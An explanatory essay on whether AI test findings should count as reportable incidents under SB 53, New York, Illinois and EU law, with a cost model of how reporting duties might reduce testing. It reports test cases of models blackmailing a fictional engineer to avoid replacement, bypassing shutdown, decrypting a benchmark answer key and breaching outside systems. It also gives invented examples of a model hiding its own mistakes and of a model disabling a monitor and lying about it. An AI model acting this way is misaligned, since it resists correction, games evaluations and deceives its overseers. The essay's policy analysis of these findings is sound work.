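# Would counting test findings as incidents deter adversarial safety testing of AI models?

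## What are test findings and incidents?

Before companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release a new AI model, their staff try to make it misbehave. They write scenarios in which lying, sabotage or breaking into a computer would help the model with its task, run the model through them many times and read what it does. A test finding is dangerous behaviour that turns up in these tests and affects nothing outside the test environment.

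In ordinary speech, an incident is something that went wrong in the world. A reportable incident is an event that developers must report to an authority under laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. People disagree about whether a test finding should ever count as a reportable incident. Counting findings would alert authorities to dangerous behaviour early, but it might also make developers less willing to look for it.

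### How developers test a model

Red teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a model to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Anthropic describes its own red teaming as a search for scenarios in which a model behaves harmfully even though the user asked for something harmless, such as help with a company's email.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it in a given test. A model can have the ability and still fail the test, for instance because its training leads it to refuse. Testers therefore often switch the safeguards off, since a refusal would tell them little about whether the model could do the task.

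A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the chance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. The researchers built tests for four tendencies, including risk aversion and giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, and found that models with similar abilities but different tendencies differed predictably in their results. The field is still young, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the set of tendencies. It gives each test item both a lower and an upper bound, because a model can have too little or too much of a trait like caution for a given task. Researchers can also move a model along the scale, which runs from −3 to +3, by rewording its standing instructions,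 so a measured tendency depends partly on the model and partly on what the testers told it.

Elicitation means setting up prompts, tools or incentives so that a behaviour appears if the model is capable of it or inclined to it. Test results depend heavily on how well this is done. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes what two organisations that test models found. Apollo Research observed that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with better elicitation, and METR found that, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version. A reassuring result may therefore come from a safe model or from a test with too little effort put into elicitation, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

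### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model will hide its own mistakes (the example and its figures are made up). The testers build a mock accounting office where the model pays invoices and writes a weekly summary for a fictional manager. They plant an error in the log of past payments that appears to be the model's own, and they give the model permission to edit the log.

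The testers run the scenario 200 times. In 6 runs, the model deletes the entry and tells the manager that the week went smoothly. The testers then make one change, adding an email to the inbox that mentions that the firm will replace the assistant after one more mistake. In the next 200 runs, the model deletes the entry 70 times. Adding the email is elicitation, and the two counts are propensity results. For a capability evaluation, the testers directly tell the model to remove the entry without leaving a trace and see whether it can.

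When writing up the test, the testers could report that the model hid an error in 35% of runs when it faced replacement, in 3% of runs when it did not, or in 19% of runs overall. They could also give the counts for both conditions and attach the email, or leave the result out because the scenario was far-fetched. Each version would be defensible to somebody, and only the developer would know that the others were possible.

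### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that draws up common standards for its mostly wealthy members, defined the terms that much later work uses. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to such harm. They count a near miss, an event that could have led to an incident, as a hazard. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept the definitions of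 incident and hazard in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

Both definitions include "development", so they do not exclude events in the laboratory. Perset and Aranda point out that a system can cause harm before it is deployed, for instance if training it infringes copyright, and that hazards can be present at any stage of a system's life. Financial and reputational damage to an organisation counts as harm to property. A test that caused enough harm could therefore be an incident under the OECD's definition. An ordinary test that goes as planned is harder to classify.

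HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) describes the best-known real example. Anthropic cast its model Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred ethical ways of staying in service, but that the scenario was designed to let it only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

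It is hard to call this an incident, because the engineer and the affair did not exist and so nobody was harmed. "Near miss" does not fit much better, because a near miss needs somebody whom the event nearly hurt. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, counts near harm as a kind of incident, which is broader than the OECD's definition. But Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell its editors to look for something independent of the system that prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. A sealed test environment that holds is closer to the second case, because the protection was there from the start. On similar grounds, the database rejected a news story about researchers who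 fooled image-recognition software with slightly altered street signs. It classed the weakness as an "issue" rather than an incident because nobody had yet exploited it.

"Hazard" is the closest fit, but an awkward one, because the test run itself could not plausibly have led to harm. The tendency it revealed could lead to harm in an office with a real engineer, so a finding is better described as evidence of a hazard than as a hazardous event. The category is also very wide. Perset and Aranda include AI-related risks in general and elements of a system's design, training and operating context. Read that broadly, it covers every deletion in the mock accounting office and every dangerous-capability test that a model passes. An authority that asked for reports of all hazards would be requesting most of what red teams produce.

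A finer scale helps somewhat to distinguish test findings from incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe four stages: a hazard, which is a condition in the system; a situation, in which that condition meets an external environment; a near miss; and a harm event. They reserve "incident" for near misses and harm events. On this scale, a contained finding stops at the hazard stage. Yet their paper's opening list of high-profile cases of harm includes both a $25.6 million scam and a demonstration that AI systems are capable of blackmail and deception. Even specialists can easily mix staged demonstrations with real harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether events with potential but unrealised harm should count as incidents as an unsettled question.

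The difficulty is that the danger in a test is staged but the behaviour is real, since the model did write the threats. Anthropic ran a simulated blackmail test on models from five developers, with 100 samples for each, and the blackmail rates ranged from 79% for DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for Claude Opus 4. It is much less certain how models would behave in a real office, because the scenario removed alternatives to blackmail that a real office would usually offer. A sceptic can fairly call the rates a product of the set-up, but a model that never blackmailed anyone under any pressure would have scored zero.

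### Why incentives matter

After a model is released, many people can notice when it does harm. Users complain, journalists write, and the public databases record what they publish. Before release, it is mostly the developer who can find problems. The developer chooses which tests to run and how hard to probe the model, sees the results first, and decides what to put in writing. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, call this an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". Some developers have promised the UK government early access to their models, which narrows the gap, but that access depends on the developers keeping their promise.

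A reporting rule for test findings is unusual because it applies to something that the developer produces on purpose and could produce less of. A duty to report fires, by contrast, has little effect on the number of fires. If each finding brings an investigation, a delay or bad press, the developer is penalized for testing. In the mock accounting office, the easiest way to avoid a report would be never to add the email about replacement. The developer could then truthfully record that the model hid its mistakes in 3% of runs.

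Publicity alone may have some of this effect. When Anthropic published the blackmail result in a 120-page safety report, Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other AI companies from being as open, though the question isn't evidence that any company had held back. Developers also have a reason to test thoroughly, because they can still guard against faults they find before release. Fortune also noted that Anthropic's tests led it to launch the model with stricter safety protocols than any earlier one. The dispute is about whether the deterrent or the incentive to test is stronger, and how much a legal duty would change that.

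### Three cases

Much of the argument goes astray because "test finding" calls up different events for different people. Three cases need separate treatment.

- **Case (a): behaviour that the testers set out to provoke.** The blackmail of the fictional engineer belongs here. So do the high-pressure simulations in which, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheating.
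- **Case (b): misbehaviour that the testers were not looking for, contained inside the test.** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, when it worked out that it was under evaluation, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key, as the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports. The test was supposed to measure research skill.
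- **Case (c): misbehaviour during a test that has an external effect,** meaning a consequence for a person or system outside the test environment. Between April and July 2026 Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which appears in the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), is another example.

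The OECD's public monitor labels the Sonnet simulations and the decrypted answer key as hazards, and the access to the three organisations as an incident. An earlier entry, *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), labels the Claude Opus 4 blackmail as a hazard, together with experiments in which OpenAI's o3 bypassed shutdown commands. These labels deserve only modest weight, because language models assign them from news coverage and the OECD does not present the entries as its official view, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Still, the labels follow the definitions sensibly enough, and they show a limit of those definitions, since sorting by harm separates case (c) from the other two but does not distinguish (a) from (b).

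A duty to report affects incentives quite differently in (a) and (b). In (a), it burdens the search itself, because the harder testers push, the more they have to report. In (b), the developer learned something it had not been looking for, perhaps from a routine test it would have run anyway.

The boundary between them is not always clear, however. HuffPost quotes Anthropic's report that early versions of Claude Opus 4 readily took actions like planning terrorist attacks when prompted. Anthropic said this behavior had not been the primary focus of its investigation. The testers did prompt for it, which suggests case (a), but it was not their main target, which suggests (b). To classify it, one would have to ask the developer what the test was for.

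Case (c) has a clearer boundary because the three organisations have their own servers and records, so someone other than the developer can check what happened. The boundary also does not depend on who was at fault. The OECD entry traces the access to misconfigured test environments, so the models may have been carrying out an exercise in which the organisations' systems appeared to be practice targets, but the effect on the organisations was the same.

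### The argument and the two replies

The deterrence argument is that developers will test less, test more gently or record less if test findings become reportable. Wei and Heim give a related warning that a voluntary scheme for learning from incidents would fail if the prospect of fines deterred reporting.

One reply is that dangerous behaviour can show up in tests before it hurts anyone, so a rule that excludes test findings loses early warnings. Kolt and colleagues therefore want developers to report red-teaming results as well as near misses.

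The other reply is that a rule exempting tests gives developers a reason to label an event with external effects as a test result or research finding. Sidhu and colleagues quote wording from SB 53 that excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit" it. That exclusion depends on the evaluation's purpose, which the developer itself defines.

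## Which test findings must developers report by law?

The law requires developers to report almost no test findings as incidents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require AI developers to report certain incidents, but these laws mostly concern harm that has already happened to people or property. A contained test finding harms nobody, so it usually falls outside these laws without any special exemption. The evaluation exclusion in California's SB 53 applies to only one kind of event, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Developers do have to report some test results in other ways, and in the EU those reports include a fair amount of detail.

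### The four events in SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents.

One reporting requirement concerns model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Developers must report unauthorised access to the weights, or their alteration or theft, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Stealing the weights of even the most capable model would therefore not be a reportable incident if nobody was hurt.

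Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts. The statute sets a high bar for "catastrophic": death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
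- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers harm from developing a model as well as from releasing it, so a test could in principle cause such an incident, but only if it did disastrous harm.

SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident when it causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control, but whatever the definition, a developer who lost control of a model for a week and recovered it with nobody hurt would have nothing to report in this category.

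These provisions on weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control have no exception for tests. If a loss of control during a red-teaming exercise led to someone's death, the developer would have to report it.

Deception is different because it can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and the Legislature put the evaluation exclusion in the deception provision. News coverage sometimes omits this provision, the only one that could apply to a test finding. For example, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise.

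### When deception is reportable

A developer must report deception only if five conditions all hold:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques.
2. It uses them against the developer.
3. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
5. It happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

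In the mock accounting office, the testers wanted to see whether the model would hide its mistakes, so the exclusion probably applies. But the finding would also fail other conditions. The model deceived a fictional manager, apparently not the developer, and a missing invoice entry is poor evidence of a risk to more than 50 lives. Claude Opus 4's blackmail of the fictional engineer also fits the conditions poorly, since the model openly threatened someone other than Anthropic. Even if California repealed the exclusion, neither finding would clearly become reportable.

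The exclusion matters for only a few red-teaming findings, but they are the ones an authority would most want to hear about. In another invented case, testers give a model a task in a simulated virus laboratory, tell it that the company is monitoring its work, and leave it a way to switch the monitor off. The model switches it off, carries on with a dangerous procedure and afterwards tells the company's staff that the monitor was running throughout. Without the exclusion, the developer would have to report this finding to the state if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

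The exemption's reach also depends on what "this behavior" means. On a narrow reading, it means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, so an evaluation designed to elicit anything else is not exempt. If a model disabled the developer's monitoring during an ordinary programming test and hid what it had done, the developer would have to report it, if the condition about catastrophic risk was also met. On a broad reading, any adversarial test in which deception might plausibly appear would be exempt. The narrow reading fits the grammar better, but SB 53 doesn't define "evaluation" or "designed to elicit".

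The narrow reading matters for case (b), misbehaviour that testers were not looking for. The exclusion would not cover Claude Opus 4.6 decrypting the answer key of a research benchmark, because that evaluation was not designed to elicit deception of Anthropic. Anthropic would still have had no duty to report it, because cheating on a benchmark is not obviously an attack on the company's monitoring and is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. The exclusion also does not cover behaviour that appears while a model is in training or doing ordinary work inside the company, since neither is an evaluation. Deception there is reportable if it meets the remaining conditions.

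The developer makes all these judgments first. SB 53 requires a report to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, but it does not require the developer to record why an event did not qualify.

### How the wording changed in 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about a public computing cluster and whistleblower protection. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The amended text of 8 July already contained the evaluation exclusion. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, sets out that text.

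That text was much broader than the final law in other respects. It required developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. They also had to report deception outside an evaluation, even without evidence that it increased catastrophic risk.

Wiener then agreed to committee amendments that broadened the duty further. They lowered the catastrophic threshold from 100 people to 50 and added a fifth reportable event, which was a model reaching for the first time a danger threshold set in its developer's own safety protocol. The committee had in mind results like the one Google reported, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. Developers learn such things from capability evaluations, and the evaluation exclusion did not apply to the fifth event, so the amendment would have made some test findings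 reportable within 15 days. This was the closest California came to counting test findings as incidents.

By the text of 5 September, the fifth event had gone and the others were narrower.

| Event | After the July committee amendments | As enacted in September |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, changes to or theft of model weights | Any unauthorised case | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
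| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | Same figures, with a narrower list of model conduct |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or property loss | Death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | Any case outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| First reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds | Reportable | Not included |

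The committee explained the narrowing in a second analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), written for a hearing on 11 September. Among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", it listed limiting certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. It did not separately list the deletion of the fifth event. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

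Neither analysis gives the deterrence argument as a reason for any of this. The committee did not explain the evaluation exclusion, and nobody it quoted claimed that developers would test less if they had to report findings. The closest objection came from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, which complained in July that companies might face investigation over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". It warned that this uncertainty would undermine research and push AI development out of California. That objection is about vague definitions and where companies do their work, though someone could extend it to testing.

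The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies raised practical objections to incident reporting, arguing that developers cannot report on incidents in products that other companies build from their models, and that 15 days may be too short to establish the facts. Anthropic, by contrast, supported the bill, writing that without it, competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes.

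The two analyses are only part of the legislative record, and someone may have made the deterrence argument in a private meeting, a letter or a floor debate. But the exclusion does not prove that California's lawmakers accepted that argument. They may just as well have thought that behaviour provoked in a test is not an incident in the ordinary sense.

Test findings did influence how the committee explained the risks that the bill addressed. The committee called the blackmail of the fictional engineer "an even more troubling case" than several other experiments, though it conceded that these behaviours came from research settings. It knew about the blackmail because Anthropic had chosen to publish the finding.

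### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report is short and gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal that Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

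These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES and the Attorney General may still pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

A large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report. Each penalty is therefore less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue, and only the Attorney General can seek it in court. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no such fine. The July amendments would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for repeated knowing violations that endangered life.

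SB 53 fines developers for failing to report an incident but not for having had one, so any deterrent effect on testing would have to come mainly from what follows a report, such as an investigation, a lawsuit or a leak.

### Other ways that California receives test results

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing. They are confidential and can contain test findings that would never count as incidents, including results from unreleased models.

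When large developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. An existing system card, the long document that companies like Anthropic publish alongside a model, satisfies this duty.

Both duties leave the developer to decide how much to include, so it could report whichever of several defensible figures looked best. A test like the one in the mock accounting office might not appear, since the summaries only concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which rules out the worst selective reporting, but it exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

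The state may also learn of test findings from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They don't need to show that an incident has occurred, so a worrying test result could be enough. The Legislature removed contractors from the protection late in the process, and the committee noted in September that this leaves outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected under these provisions.

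So far, this section has described the law as signed. In 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), and Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend ways to widen the list of reportable incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53, including its exclusion for evaluations. Illinois has adopted the same definition. Test findings that SB 53 excludes therefore do not count as critical safety incidents in either state.

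New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, which leaves much less time to work out whether an odd event in a test was deception or a software fault. The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law reduced these to $1 million and $3 million.

### The European Union

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. A company selling such a model in the EU therefore cannot lawfully stop adversarial testing to avoid a reporting duty, although it could test less aggressively.

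Article 55(1)(c) covers incidents. Providers must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

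- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act has no equivalent of California's provision on deception, and so no exclusion for evaluations. An exclusion is unnecessary because a contained finding leads to none of these results. But the harm can be far smaller than in California. One person's serious illness or serious damage to one company's property could qualify.

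"Without undue delay" is vague, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets specific deadlines. The Code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Once a signatory knows that its model was involved, it has two days to make an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for the other kinds of serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

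The Commission has also published a template for these reports, which states that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may ease a company's fear of giving its opponents evidence to use in court, though it does not stop anyone from investigating the facts in the report. SB 53 has no such provision. But the EU's penalties are much higher than California's. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

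Test findings reach the AI Office through a separate document, the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory to the Code must prepare before it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the company identified, the evaluations it ran and their results, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For the mock accounting office test, these samples could let an official read the email about replacement and judge how much it mattered. A California summary does not have to include anything this specific.

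The timing of the model report limits its value as a source of warnings. The report is due when a model goes on the market, so a company that finds something alarming in a model it never sells in Europe may not have to send one.

Whether a test finding counts as an incident may also depend on when the test takes place. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a break-in by an unreleased model during a test. The argument is weaker if the developer has signed the Code, which expects signatories to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, and it does not apply if the model is already on the market.

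### The three cases under each law

The laws differ most on case (c), misbehaviour in a test that affects someone outside it. When Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations, California's evaluation exclusion made little difference, because the state's provision on deception covers only a model that deceives its own developer, and its other provisions require injury or a catastrophe. In the EU, the duty to report would depend on whether the breach or the damage was serious enough. The table applies the wording of each law to the three cases and does not cover how officials and lawyers treated the events of 2026.

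| Case | California (15 days) | New York (72 hours) and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Behaviour that testers set out to provoke, contained in the test | Not reportable. The exclusion covers deception, and nobody comes to harm. Results may appear in summaries. | Not reportable, under the same definition | Not a serious incident. Results go into the model report. |
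| (b) Misbehaviour that testers were not looking for, contained in the test | Reportable only if the model deceived the developer to subvert its controls and so demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion probably does not apply. | Same as California | Not a serious incident. Relevant results go into the model report. |
| (c) Misbehaviour in a test with an external effect | Reportable if it causes death or injury through loss of control or misuse of the weights, if it causes catastrophic harm, or if it meets all the conditions for deception. A break-in alone is usually not enough. | Same as California | Reportable if the harm is serious; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. Unclear for models not yet on the market. |

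## How could a reporting duty reduce testing?

A duty to report test findings would discourage developers from looking for faults if reporting a fault hurts them more than catching it early helps them. The laws described above cover almost no contained findings, so the deterrence argument is mostly a prediction about rules that don't exist yet. Economic theory supports the prediction under some conditions, and a simple calculation suggests that developers would give up their most aggressive tests first. How much testing would stop depends on how much a report would hurt a developer, which the argument's proponents have not estimated.

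### Who makes the argument

A developer that never looked for faults would avoid the staff time, investigations, delays and lawsuits that reports might bring. If its model later did harm, the consequences might be worse, but they might never come, or might fall on somebody else.

A reporting duty also burdens developers more when they test more thoroughly. A careful developer may report forty findings in a year while a careless rival reports two, and anyone who compares the counts may conclude that the careful developer's model is more dangerous. This can reduce testing even if everyone at the company acts in good faith. A manager with a fixed budget can choose tests that are unlikely to produce reports, and a company lawyer can ask whether a far-fetched scenario is necessary. A fault that the skipped tests would have revealed then stays in the model, and the authority receives no report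 of it.

Kolt and colleagues make the argument most plainly, listing among the obstacles to their own reporting scheme that a legal obligation to disclose safety-test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They give this one sentence and no evidence. But they also predict that mandatory reporting of evaluation results could discourage developers from rushing ahead at the expense of safety, because less cautious companies would face more scrutiny. They do not say which effect they expect to be larger.

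The Frontier Model Forum made a related argument in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The members of this industry body are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since March 2025 they have had a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum worries that overly broad reporting duties would discourage such early warnings, because companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part in a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report. It would therefore leave near misses and worrying signals to voluntary channels and require reports only for events that meet precise thresholds.

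That argument is about sharing, and a company could share less without testing less. The members also have an interest in the outcome, since they would have to file the reports. The brief gives no example of a company that withheld a warning for fear of a reporting duty. Still, the brief shows that the largest developers expect companies to respond to such duties by protecting themselves.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) offer a more persuasive version of this argument because they have the opposite policy aim. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they call for much wider reporting after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, yet they accept that a badly designed duty could backfire. If a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it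 less rigorously. California's summaries of internal-use assessments have something of this weakness, because the developer largely decides what goes into them. Arnold and Llerena think lawmakers can fix the problem by setting minimum requirements. They also point out that under mostly voluntary reporting, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies that stay quiet. A duty that applied to everyone could reduce this existing penalty for openness.

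### The developer's calculation

A short calculation shows when the argument holds. All its figures are invented.

Let p be the probability that a new AI model has a serious fault, and s the probability that a test finds the fault if it is there. The test costs k. Finding the fault before release is worth B to the developer, which can then repair the model instead of dealing with accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. Reporting the finding costs R, which includes everything that follows from the report as well as the work of writing it. A developer that cares only about these costs and benefits tests if

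ps(B − R) > k.

The left-hand side is the chance of finding a fault multiplied by the developer's gain from finding it. Suppose that p is 0.2, s is 0.5, k is $1 million and B is $40 million. The test then has a 10% chance of finding a fault. Without a reporting duty, the expected gain is $4 million, which exceeds the $1 million cost, so the developer runs the test. If R reaches $30 million, the developer gains only $10 million from each fault it finds. The expected gain falls to $1 million, which no longer exceeds the cost, so the developer drops the test.

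Suppose the testers can push harder, as they did in the mock accounting office when they added the email about replacement. The harder test raises s to 0.6 and costs another $0.5 million. It increases the chance of finding a fault from 10% to only 12%, so without a reporting duty the extra effort is worth $0.8 million. Once R reaches $15 million, the extra effort is worth only the $0.5 million it costs, and the developer goes back to the basic test. Between $15 million and $30 million, the developer can still truthfully say that it tests its model, but it no longer runs the harder test, which catches faults the basic test misses.

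A broad definition of a reportable finding can reduce testing further. Suppose the basic test also turns up 20 trivial oddities that cost $0.1 million each to report. That adds $2 million to the cost of the test whether or not the model has a serious fault, and the developer now drops the test once R reaches $10 million. The effect on the harder test is greater. If it turns up four more oddities than the basic one, its extra cost rises to $0.9 million, which is more than the extra effort is worth even if reporting a serious fault costs nothing.

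| Test (invented figures) | Cost, including trivial reports | The developer drops it once R reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | $1 million | $30 million |
| Harder test, compared with the basic one | $0.5 million extra | $15 million |
| Basic test with 20 trivial reportable findings | $3 million | $10 million |
| Harder test with 24 trivial reportable findings, compared with the basic one | $0.9 million extra | Not worth running at any R |

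Trivial reports also burden the authority. Wei and Heim caution against setting reporting thresholds so low that reports of doubtful use overwhelm the system. A definition that covers every odd behaviour could therefore discourage good tests and make important results from the remaining tests harder to find.

By the same calculation, a reporting duty easily discourages searches for rare dangers. If p is 0.06 instead of 0.2, the developer drops the basic test once R reaches about $6.7 million. This matters because an authority concerned with catastrophes is mostly interested in unlikely faults.

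### Four ways to respond

In practice, a developer has at least four ways to reduce the burden of reporting, not just the choice considered so far between running a test and dropping it.

A developer can run fewer tests. This is the easiest response for outsiders to notice, at least if the developer publishes a list of its tests with each model. Journalists and rival researchers can then ask why a sabotage test that appeared in last year's safety report is missing from this year's.

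A reporting duty can make tests gentler. The testers in the accounting office could leave out the email, give the model fewer tools or stop after 20 runs instead of 200, any of which would lower s in the calculation. The gentler test can keep the old test's name and produce a better-looking score. A reporting duty would probably encourage this response most, because gentler testing saves nearly as much as cancelling the test and is much harder to prove.

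A developer can respond to a reporting duty by keeping thinner records. Staff might write down an average and delete the transcripts, or discuss an awkward result in a meeting and never describe it as a finding. This works best for misbehaviour that the testers were not looking for. A developer runs ordinary benchmarks for commercial reasons and would be unlikely to cancel them because of a reporting duty, but it might read the transcripts less closely. Thin records also make faults harder for the developer to repair, because its engineers need the details.

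A company can also put its lawyers in charge of testing. If they commission a test in order to give legal advice, the company may be able to keep the results out of court as privileged communications. Many American states have a more explicit privilege for companies that audit their own compliance with pollution rules. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) explains that opponents in a lawsuit can neither demand the confidential audit documents nor use them as evidence. With privilege, the company at least still runs the test, and Guerrero and Innes found that audit privileges tended to reduce toxic pollution by encouraging companies to audit themselves. But privilege usually protects communications and documents, so a company with a clear duty to report the underlying fact might still have to do so. Privilege also gives the company a reason to show the results to as few people as possible, which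 could keep them from the engineers and outside researchers who would learn most from them.

### When concealment pays

A developer that has found a fault can also break the law and say nothing. Let d be the chance that somebody discovers the concealment, and F the total penalty if they do, including the damage to the company's reputation. If the company cares only about money, it conceals the finding when

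dF < R.

*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a similar choice for a seller who must reveal what it knows about its product. An auditor, reporter or investigator sometimes discovers that the seller withheld information, and the seller then pays damages to the buyers.

Stricter enforcement against concealment can reduce testing, because a developer that hides a fault can still repair it. Suppose that a report costs $35 million, which is enough to make an honest developer drop the basic test, and that the penalty for concealment is $50 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, a dishonest developer expects to lose only $5 million by concealing a fault, so it runs the test and repairs any fault in secret. If the government raises the chance of discovery to 80%, the expected penalty rises to $40 million, which is more than the cost of a report. The developer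 then stops testing, because the test isn't worthwhile if a report costs $35 million. The authority receives no report in either case, but under strict enforcement the fault also goes unrepaired.

Strict enforcement works much better when reports cost less. If R is $12 million and the chance of discovery is still 80%, the developer runs the basic test and reports what it finds.

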